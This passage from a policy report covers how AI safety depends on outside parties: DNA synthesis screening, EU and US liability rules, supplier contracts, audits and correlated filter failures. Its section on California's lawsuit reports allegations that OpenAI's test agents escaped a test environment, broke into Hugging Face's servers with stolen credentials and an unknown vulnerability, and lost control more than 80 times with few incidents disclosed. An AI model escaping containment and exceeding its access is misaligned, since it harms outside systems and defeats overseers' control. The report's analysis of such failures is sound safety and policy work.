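The safeguard then sits inside equipment that the person under suspicion controls, as with location checks on smuggled chips. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore calls for tamper-resistant screening, secure log-ins, audits and regular updates. Updates matter because a machine that had missed the 2025 patch, for instance, would still be using software that AI-redesigned toxins could get past.

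Machines already in laboratories leave a bigger gap. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out to *Science*. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time to secure these machines.

### What AI developers can do for suppliers

The Microsoft study shows one way an AI company can strengthen a safeguard it doesn't control. Microsoft had no authority over the screening companies, but it found the weakness, told them about it privately, and spent ten months helping them fix it. The companies cooperated because they wanted the fix. This is encouraging, but it depended on individuals who took an interest, and nobody is obliged to repeat the work when the next generation of design models comes out.

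Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function so that a DNA supplier could tell where a design came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. Watermarking would only help with models whose developers add it, and the Wittmann study used open-source models. A watermark also wouldn't show whether a protein is dangerous. Many honest scientists now use AI to design proteins, so a supplier that treated every watermark as suspicious would soon have too many legitimate orders to check.

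Sharing warnings might be more useful. If a developer bans a user for trying to design a toxin, and a supplier receives a strange order from the same person a week later, neither company knows what the other saw. Under the new American policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A developer could report its most serious cases to the same office, which could then match the names. Many students ask chatbots alarming questions about diseases, so the threshold for such a report would have to be high to avoid flagging large numbers of innocent students.

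A developer could also include supplier screening as an assumption in its safety case. The assumption would have to be something like "a person who obtains a dangerous design from this model will be unable to get the DNA". But that person, not the developer, chooses the supplier, and no developer could defend the assumption on the published evidence. It could defend the weaker claim that screening will make the attempt slower and riskier for many people.

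### Physical checkpoints or safer models

Some biosecurity specialists think DNA screening deserves more effort than it gets, and perhaps more than further safeguards on models. Its main advantage is that it works the same way whichever model someone used. A refusal by Claude or ChatGPT does not stop someone using an open model with its safeguards removed, or a trained biologist who uses no AI, but a supplier's check applies to both. The field is also small, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security by IFP's count, so each additional person could make a noticeable difference.

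The counterargument is that suppliers' checks are too patchy to rely on. Zakaria and colleagues argue that if a determined buyer can find one company that doesn't check, the care taken by the others gives little protection.

How far this is true depends on what the buyer knows. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, 80% of suppliers screen orders, and their software misses 3% of dangerous ones, a dangerous order gets through 20% + (80% × 3%) = 22.4% of the time. Perfect software would only reduce that to 20%, whereas getting 95% of suppliers to screen with the same imperfect software would reduce it to about 8%. The 3% comes from test designs, not real orders, and the other inputs are invented. Still, the example suggests that getting more suppliers to screen would probably do more good than perfecting the software already in use.

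In each of these cases, a buyer who knew which supplier to use would get through. That's why Monrad and colleagues list "strategic ambiguity" among their goals, meaning that outsiders shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with the needs of AI developers, who would want each supplier's failure rate to judge how much protection screening gives, because the same rates would help an attacker choose a supplier. Giving the results only to regulators and a few vetted developers, as IBBIS does with the Wittmann data, might satisfy both concerns.

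Suppliers also check only one step in developing a biological weapon, the DNA order, while Mehta and Hopkins write that AI now touches nearly every stage, from the first idea to dispersal. A supplier can't stop a model from giving advice on stages that involve no order, but the developer can train the model to refuse. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening could keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective. Monrad and colleagues say they would give up on screening if it stopped being worth the effort.

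On balance, there is a strong case for spending more on screening, which is cheap and protects against people no AI developer can reach. But a developer deciding whether to release a model this winter has to work with suppliers as they are now. Most of the American screening requirements haven't taken effect and the European ones are still a proposal, so the prospect of better screening in 2030 is a poor reason to relax a model's safeguards today.

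Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it came from a laboratory or from nature.

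## How law, contract and liability rules divide responsibility

If a supplier ships dangerous DNA to someone who designed it with a chatbot, the victims could blame the supplier, the model's developer or the government that left screening optional. Lawmakers can assign responsibility in roughly four ways, and most existing rules combine them.

### Four ways to allocate responsibility

One option is to make the developer answer for the whole chain. An injured person then has one company to sue, usually one with money, and doesn't have to work out whether the model, the age check or the cloud was at fault. A developer that pays for every failure also has a strong reason to test its partners, drop the bad ones and design its product to cope when a check goes down. The main objection is that it would pay for failures it can't prevent. It can replace an identity-check vendor, but it can't make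 a DNA company it has never contacted look harder at an order. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that putting the full burden on any one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. (Microsoft, which sells both AI models and cloud services, funded the research.)

Making each party liable for what it controls avoids that unfairness. The app store would pay for inaccurate age records, for example, and the app maker for ignoring the age signal. But someone can still get hurt when every party has met its duty. The 12-year-old who borrowed her mother's phone reached the adult companion even though every company had followed the law. Dividing responsibility also leaves the injured person to find out which company failed, usually from records that only the companies have.

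The state can also regulate the third party directly, even when that party has no dealings with the AI developer. A legislature can order every DNA supplier to screen its customers, which a developer can't do. One official inspection can replace the thousands of questionnaires that a supplier's customers would otherwise send it. The drawback is that the safeguard then depends on the regulator. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months late, and NIST's part in it still depends on available funding. Developers may also take official approval as proof that a safeguard works and do less checking themselves.

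Finally, the customer can take on the duty, as a bank does when it reviews alerts about its own staff. The argument for this is that a large customer knows what its employees are supposed to be doing and can ask for a lower price in return for accepting the risk. The argument is much weaker for someone who taps "accept" on a phone, and it fails for people who aren't customers, such as the people in Civitai's fake sexual images, who never agreed to anything.

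When a component causes injury, it seems fairest for the company that chose it and built it into its product to compensate the injured person first, then dispute the cost with its suppliers. Direct regulation looks better for outside parties such as DNA suppliers, because the company has no contract with them under which to recover that cost.

### The cheapest avoider

Economists of law have a test for choosing between these options. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions rather than to punish whoever behaved worst.

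Suppose a flaw in an age check will cause €200,000 of harm a year. The vendor could fix it for €20,000, while the chatbot company could work around it for €90,000. If the vendor bears the loss, it will spend the €20,000. If the chatbot company bears the loss, the result may be the same, because it would rather pay the vendor €20,000 for the fix than spend €90,000 on a workaround. Who bears the loss therefore matters less when the two companies can bargain easily, and a lot when one is a gatekeeper that doesn't negotiate or a company the other has no dealings with.

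The test is much harder to apply when the harm arises from how two systems interact. Suppose an app store sends an empty reply when a parent declines to share a child's age, and a chatbot app assumes the user is an adult whenever it receives an empty reply. Both pieces of software work as their makers intended. The store could add a code meaning "declined", or the app could treat an empty reply as "age unknown", and either change might take an afternoon. Discovering the problem is harder, because the store's operator doesn't know how thousands of apps interpret its replies, and the app maker may not know why a reply is empty.

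Other connections between two companies' systems need work from both companies. If the app maker and the store could fix a problem together for €10,000 each, but the app maker would need €100,000 to fix it alone, the two companies together are the cheapest avoider. A rule that puts the whole loss on the app maker gives the store no reason to spend its €10,000.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. By that standard, perhaps nobody is accountable for the empty reply. It seems better to ask who could most easily have looked for the problem. Here that is the app maker, which can test its app against every reply the store might send.

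### When a duty on one company weakens another's effort

A legal duty on one company can also change how hard its partners try. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it, which is a deployer in this report's terms. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
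2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level *a*.
4. The deployer raises it to a final level *b*, and they share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, their payoffs are:

Developer: δrb − c₀a²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rb − c₁(b − a)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each company's safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the last, so it is efficient for the companies to divide the work.

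If *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

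Without a rule, each company does half the safety work. Once the deployer must reach 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety, because the deployer will make up the difference as long as it still earns something. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level will reduce safety. A minimum at or above that level can't reduce safety, but the developer may leave the deployer with no profit, as the third row shows.

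Minimum safety requirements for both the developer and the deployer can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. Neither would do the extra work voluntarily, because once the developer had done its part, the deployer would gain by cutting its own effort. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. They also solved 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mostly at the deployer could make the product less safe.

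The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, though it grows when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. The fall in the developer's work from 0.25 to zero may be more worrying in practice, because a deployer's safeguards sometimes fail and there would then be no backup.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers pay more for a safer product, each company can predict the other's response, and every violation of the rule is punished. The economic model also assumes that one company's safety work can replace the other's. That is plausible for filtering harmful answers, but a well-behaved AI model can't make up for an age signal that reports a child as an adult. Because the economic model assumes that the companies share revenue, it is of little use for understanding an AI developer and a DNA supplier. It covers minimum standards, not lawsuits after an accident. The result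 is a good reason to be suspicious of weak duties that fall only on deployers, but nobody has measured the effect in real companies.

### What the AI Act requires from suppliers

The EU's AI Act gives each company duties according to its role. The heaviest duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that sells it under its own name for a use such as hiring or credit scoring. A provider can't meet those duties without information from its suppliers.

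The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording in force since July 2026. It requires the provider and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models aren't, even if they release the model openly. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

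A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is used for. If a recruitment agency uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original seller must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency access for testing. This is close to the component safety case that Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to offer. But the seller is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the agency would then have to meet the provider's duties without the seller's help.

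*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes other situations in which the written agreement may be hard to get. A provider that rents a model through a cloud company has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer. An AI agent may choose a web service while working, so the service's owner may never learn that a high-risk system relies on it. Many such services are free to use but not open-source, so the exemption doesn't obviously cover them.

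Schnurr also warns that suppliers with vague or excessive duties may refuse to serve high-risk customers, which would be a particular loss in medicine. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers, were among the companies that supported or advised on the paper's series. But the warning is reasonable, since a supplier with thousands of customers could easily do without the few that need special paperwork.

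The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable.

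Even then, Article 25 will apply to few of the dependencies in this report. A companion chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, and a DNA supplier provides nothing to the AI system whose misuse it might prevent.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation after harm occurs. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. But a substantial software update counts as a new release, so an older chatbot could come under the new rules when its maker changes the model.

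A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused their injury. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The "manufacturer" can be the company that developed the product or one that sells it under its own name, so a firm that puts its brand on another company's model can't avoid liability just by blaming the developer.

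A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component within its control. A digital service counts as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The service is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer built it in, connected it, or consented to someone else doing so. The Directive's recitals give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app. If the buyer downloads the app from another company's website and the app causes damage, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker. But making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand doesn't by itself count as consent.

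Some open-source developers are exempt from liability. If a volunteer project releases a free model outside any commercial activity and a company builds it into a product, the company, not the project, is liable for the model's defects.

Some countries will not be ready in time. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so Austrian consumers may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

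### A claim after an age check fails

Suppose in 2028 a 15-year-old girl, in a country that has applied the Directive, downloads a new companion app. The app maker rents its model from a developer and buys age checks from an outside vendor. All three companies are based in the EU. A faulty update makes the vendor's software classify every user as an adult. The girl gets the adult version, which encourages her to keep losing weight, and she spends three weeks in hospital with an eating disorder. Her treatment costs €40,000, and the court awards another €20,000 for her suffering, as her country's law allows. She had also spent €300 on the app.

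| Company | Liable to the girl? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Very probably, because it built the faulty check into its product | The app was as safe as the public could expect |
| Age-check vendor | Probably, as the maker of the defective component | The app's design, or the app maker's instructions, caused the defect |
| Model developer | Only if the model was defective too | The model's behaviour was acceptable for an adult |
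| App store | Probably not | It can identify the app maker |

The app maker can't avoid liability by showing that the check worked when the app was released, because it remains liable for later defects in software within its control. The vendor's defence might succeed if the app maker had told it to skip a safety step, but not if the vendor's own update was the sole cause of the defect. The developer is more exposed to liability than it appears, since a model that encourages any user to starve seems hard to defend.

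Under joint and several liability, the girl can claim the full €60,000 from any liable company, though she can collect it only once. This protects her if one of the companies has gone bankrupt. Neither a contract nor a national ceiling can reduce the amount. She can't recover the €300 under the Directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, but she may have a claim under contract law.

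To prove her case, she will probably need the vendor's error logs. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. She therefore has good reason to sue the vendor as well as the app maker, even if the app maker could easily pay the damages.

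Suppose the app maker pays her the €60,000 and then seeks a contribution from the vendor. National law governs how they share the loss, and their contract may change the result. If a court puts 80% of the responsibility on the vendor, these are some possible outcomes:

| Contract between the companies | App maker recovers | App maker finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the vendor's liability | €48,000 | €12,000 |
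| Vendor's liability capped at €15,000 | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| Vendor is a small company and the app maker waived its claim | €0 | €60,000 |

The Directive specifically allows the waiver in the last row for small software companies. The cap in the second row binds only the two companies, so if the girl had sued the vendor first, the vendor would have had to pay her the full €60,000, whatever the app maker had agreed to.

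The case becomes harder if the mistake came from an age signal instead of a vendor. Suppose a grandparent had set up the girl's phone with their own birthday. The operating system would have worked as designed, so its maker would probably not be liable. The app maker couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the grandparent, because another person's mistake doesn't count against an injured user. But the girl would first have to show that the app was defective. She could argue that the public expects a companion app to notice when a user registered as an adult keeps mentioning her homework.

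Under the Directive's recitals, a product that relies on an internet connection may also be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops. An app that fails open, unlocking its adult version whenever the age check is offline, looks like a similar case.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

The Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for privacy breaches, discrimination or purely financial loss. So it wouldn't cover the shopper whose agent bought headphones, or the Discord users whose passports leaked, unless the leak also led to a kind of harm the Directive covers. A business can't claim for its own losses either.

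The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over an AI company's fault, but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is split over whether to bring such rules back. A Green MEP who wants them told the other side, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gap left by the directive's withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain.

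### What contracts disclaim and cap

The contract often determines who pays for losses that the Directive doesn't cover. Standard cloud and AI contracts tend to provide the service "as is", exclude lost profits, and cap the supplier's remaining liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. A company that pays €1,000 a month for a model and loses €500,000 when its monitoring fails might recover €12,000. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for particular problems, such as data breaches.

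An indemnity is one company's promise to cover claims that a third party makes against another company. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers indemnities against some copyright claims. These don't cover claims from a customer's user who was hurt because a safeguard failed. Suppliers also often require customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from how the customer used the service.

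Consumers can also bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers with the losses its AI agent causes, and that the Directive wouldn't change this because the losses are financial.

Caps are defensible because a cloud company that charges a few cents for a request can't insure every use a customer might make of the answer, and without caps it would have to charge everyone more. The customer also knows better than the supplier what is at stake. But a cap set at a year's fees is unrelated to the harm a failed safeguard can cause, so it gives the supplier little financial reason to improve the safeguard. A more sensible contract would keep the low cap for ordinary faults and set a much higher one for the few functions that the customer has told the supplier it relies on for safety. The supplier would then know about the extra risk and could charge for it.

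### DORA and the supervision of critical suppliers

Banks also depend on infrastructure they do not control when they use cloud companies, and the EU has regulated this since January 2025 through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it uses an outside technology supplier. Its contracts for important functions must give it the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and it must have a plan for leaving the supplier. Banks must also keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to regulators.

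The registers let European regulators see which suppliers a large part of the financial system relies on. They can designate a supplier as critical after considering how much damage its failure would do and how easily banks could replace it. In November 2025, they designated the first 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes.

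A supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it must explain a refusal, and national regulators can ultimately order banks to stop using that supplier. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can also impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a supplier with revenue of €36.5 billion a year, that is at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

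DORA would be a good model for some AI dependencies. It keeps the bank responsible to its customers while giving a public body the access that a small bank could not negotiate. A similar law could have one regulator examine a large age-check vendor or a cloud company's misuse monitoring on behalf of every developer that relies on it. This approach would work less well for DNA suppliers, because an attacker can choose a small one that no regulator would call critical.

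A bank's DORA register lists its contracts, but a register for AI safety would have to list every outside safeguard that the developer's safety case assumes, including those run by parties it has no contract with. DORA is also mainly about keeping services running and secure. A regulator can tell fairly easily when a cloud service has gone down, but a misuse monitor that misses half of all attacks may appear to be working normally.

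### California's case against OpenAI

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European Directive for AI, so responsibility often depends on state law and older legal ideas. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the filing, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

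In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on two state laws. He argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

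Bonta argues in the complaint's introduction that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He puts that responsibility on the companies developing the models. The introduction blames only OpenAI, but the suit also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add others later.

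Calabresi's test seems to favour California here. Hugging Face could hardly have fixed a vulnerability it didn't know about, and every other website would have had to prepare for the same agents, whereas OpenAI could have isolated one test environment. The answer would be less clear if the agents had used a flaw that Hugging Face had known about and left unfixed for a year.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs having the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, though it may be a good argument for rules that cover all of them.

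California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger figure. The court orders probably matter more, because they could set a standard for how a developer must contain its tests.

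Courts have started to divide responsibility between the companies that supply AI and those that use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two rulings from 2024. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for them. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. A supplier may therefore be liable to people who are not its customers.

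## How one organisation can know that another's safeguard works

A chatbot company that buys age checks can't see inside the vendor's software, but it needs to know whether the checks work before someone is hurt and a court asks what it knew about its supplier. It can collect six main kinds of evidence, ranging from the vendor's own assurances to constant monitoring. The stronger kinds generally cost more, and some are available only under a contract.

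### Statements and questionnaires

The vendor's website might claim that its software stops 95% of under-18s. Such a claim is easy to obtain, and a specific one is useful because a customer can sue if it is false. But the figure means little unless the customer knows the ages and photographs used in the test. In NIST's tests, the same Yoti prototype judged 1% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, so a vendor could honestly advertise very different numbers by testing different teenagers.

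A customer can send a supplier a questionnaire with questions of its choosing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one with more than 250 questions, so a supplier can answer once and send the same file to every customer. Questionnaires take some staff time on each side and expose suppliers that have no plan at all for, say, a data breach. However, nobody checks the answers, and the standard questions are mostly about data security. An age-check vendor could encrypt all its data and answer every question perfectly even if its check lets through a third of 17-year-olds.

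A short list of questions about the safeguard itself would be more useful: what share of 17-year-olds got through the age check in the last test, who ran that test, what the service sends when it is down, and which other companies handle the selfie.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

For a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

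A Type 2 report is evidence of how carefully a supplier runs its business. The auditor might take a sample of software updates and check that a second person approved each one, which is relevant if a bad update could make an age checker classify everybody as an adult. However, the supplier chooses most of the controls, and the criteria set no maximum error rate for guessing ages. The "processing integrity" category comes closest to covering such errors, because it concerns whether a system's output is complete and accurate, but the supplier can leave it out.

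Customers should also check two less obvious parts of the report, which list the controls the auditor assumed the customer would run and any subcontractors the report excludes. Auditors call such an exclusion a "carve-out". If the vendor rents its face analysis from another company, a clean report may not cover the software that estimates ages.

The supplier usually pays tens of thousands of dollars for the audit, so the auditor's client is the company being audited. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, and that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses. Desai runs a firm that sells these audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules for her competitors, but both warnings seem right.

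SOC 2 reports may become more useful for AI, as KPMG expects the next version of the AICPA's criteria to cover AI. Desai also describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Testing every quarter is a big improvement on an annual report, though a developer can replace a model several times in a quarter.

### Inspections, joint tests and monitoring

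A right to inspect lets the customer send its own experts to check things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether the vendor deletes selfies after seven days. Inspections are expensive, although several customers can share one. A supplier with advance notice can also hide problems, or even stage the whole site, as the chip smugglers allegedly did with their replica servers.

In a joint test, the two companies connect their systems and run realistic cases from beginning to end. Volunteers of known ages could take selfies in bad light, some of them more than once, while the testers record which version of the chatbot opens. The testers would also try an expired passport, an empty reply and a vendor outage. This is the first kind of evidence on the list that reliably catches mistakes in the handover between the companies. The test requires engineers from both companies and parents'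 consent for the younger volunteers, and an update the following week can make the results obsolete.

A company can also test a whole process without the supplier's help, as the red team did by posing as a customer of DNA suppliers. An AI developer couldn't casually repeat that test, because ordering suspicious DNA under a false name could get it into serious trouble.

Continuous monitoring can detect when an update breaks a safeguard. If a tenth of users normally fail an age check, the chance that 100 in a row pass is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If a faulty update passed everyone, a simple alarm could therefore catch it within about a hundred users. It would not catch an error present from the start. If 3% of adult accounts have always belonged to children whose grandparents set up the phone, the pass rate looks normal every day. Monitoring also needs permanent staff and, in many designs,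 access to data that customers would rather keep private.

An app maker can read Apple's documentation, test its own app against the age signal and monitor the replies it receives, but it can't make Apple fill in a questionnaire or open its offices to inspection. A developer that has never contacted a DNA supplier is mostly limited to public statements and whatever a regulator publishes.

### What each part assumes and guarantees

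All this evidence can still be about the wrong thing. A vendor may prove that it reads passports accurately when the app maker needed to know who was holding the phone. To catch such mismatches, engineers write a "contract" for each component. This is a technical statement, not a legal agreement, of what the component assumes about everything around it and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The car industry calls these assumptions "assumptions of use".

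The safety case is then used to check that something guarantees each assumption. No app store publishes a contract like this for its age signal, but the first row below shows what one could look like, and the second shows a possible contract for the app maker.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Store's age signal | S1. The account has the holder's true birthday. S2. The app requests the signal at every launch. | The range matches the birthday on the account. "Declined" and "unavailable" have separate codes. |
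| Chatbot app | C1. The range describes the person using the chatbot. C2. Every reply contains either a range or a reason for its absence. | It requests the signal at every launch. It gives the teenage version to anyone reported as under 18 or of unknown age. |

S2 and C2 each have a matching guarantee in the other row. C1 does not, because the app needs a guarantee about the person and the store's guarantee is about the account. S1 depends on whoever set up the phone, and that person has made no guarantee.

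The app maker can weaken C1 to "the range describes the account holder", which is true more often. But then it can no longer claim that children never reach the adult version, unless it adds another component, such as software that checks the conversation for signs of a child. The maker of an ordinary assistant might accept the weaker claim, but the maker of a sexual companion probably shouldn't.

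Two contracts can also depend on each other. An age-check vendor might accept a high error rate because it assumes the chatbot company will notice children later, while the chatbot company stops looking because the vendor has passed them. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after a successful Persona check, so a vendor that made this assumption about OpenAI would be wrong.

Guarantees are harder to write for a language model than for a chip. "The model responds suitably to teenagers" is too vague to check. A developer could instead guarantee that a specific version of the model gave unsuitable answers in at most one of 1,000 specified test conversations. The app maker could at least repeat that test.

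### Two filters that miss the same requests

Many systems use a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. Suppose a developer's filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a third party's filter misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 5% × 10% = 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But a request that gets past one filter may be more likely than average to get past the other. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 5% × 50% = 2.5% get through, five times as many.

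| Of 1,000 harmful requests | Independent misses | Linked misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter misses | 50 | 50 |
| Third party's filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 5 | 25 |

The first two rows are identical in both columns. Each company could measure its own error rate honestly, have an auditor confirm it, and still not know which column describes the combined system. The two rates alone are consistent with any number from 0 to 50 getting past both safeguards.

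The difference matters even more with a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance, that rises to 72%.

A fairly small joint test can distinguish the two cases. The developer collects 50 harmful requests that got past its own filter and sends them to the third party. The third party's filter should miss about five of the 50 if the misses are independent, and about 25 if they are linked as in the table. The developer may hesitate to share requests that defeat its filter, but it only has to share 50, with one company, under a confidentiality agreement. Proving that a combined system is good takes far more testing. The companies would need about 600 tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests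 get through.

### Shared vendors and shared clouds

Safeguards that have something in common are more likely to miss the same attacks. Two companies may build their filters on the same open model, or train them on the same public collection of attacks, and end up with the same blind spots. Before the 2025 update, DNA screening tools shared a blind spot for AI-redesigned toxins, so a supplier that ran two of them would have gained much less from the second than it expected.

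Safeguards that share a cloud are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose a misuse filter and its backup are each down for 1% of the year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from outages of a shared cloud and the rest is independent, both are down together for about nine and a half hours.

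On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and X at once. Cloudflare explained that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The larger file exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software and crashed it. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours, and Cloudflare needed nearly six to fix everything.

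A user who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT therefore lost both, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models. The fault also began in a safeguard. Some customers on Cloudflare's older software stayed online, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which normally means it hasn't computed one. Low scores indicate bots, so websites that blocked everyone below a certain score turned away real people.

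A company can look for these links by asking each supplier which cloud, network provider and underlying model it uses, and comparing the answers. It may also have to ask about the suppliers' own suppliers, which the accountability horizon makes harder. Running a backup on a second cloud costs more, and it only helps if the two clouds don't depend on the same network company.

### Auditing a cascade of components

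The components of an AI system can interact badly even if every safeguard is running. In a 2026 conference paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argued that auditors usually miss these interactions. Model audits examine what a model can do in controlled conditions, often changing one component at a time. Application audits examine the finished product, so they may find a harmful result without finding its cause. Neumann and Singh call the process in between a "cascade", in which each component changes what the next one receives.

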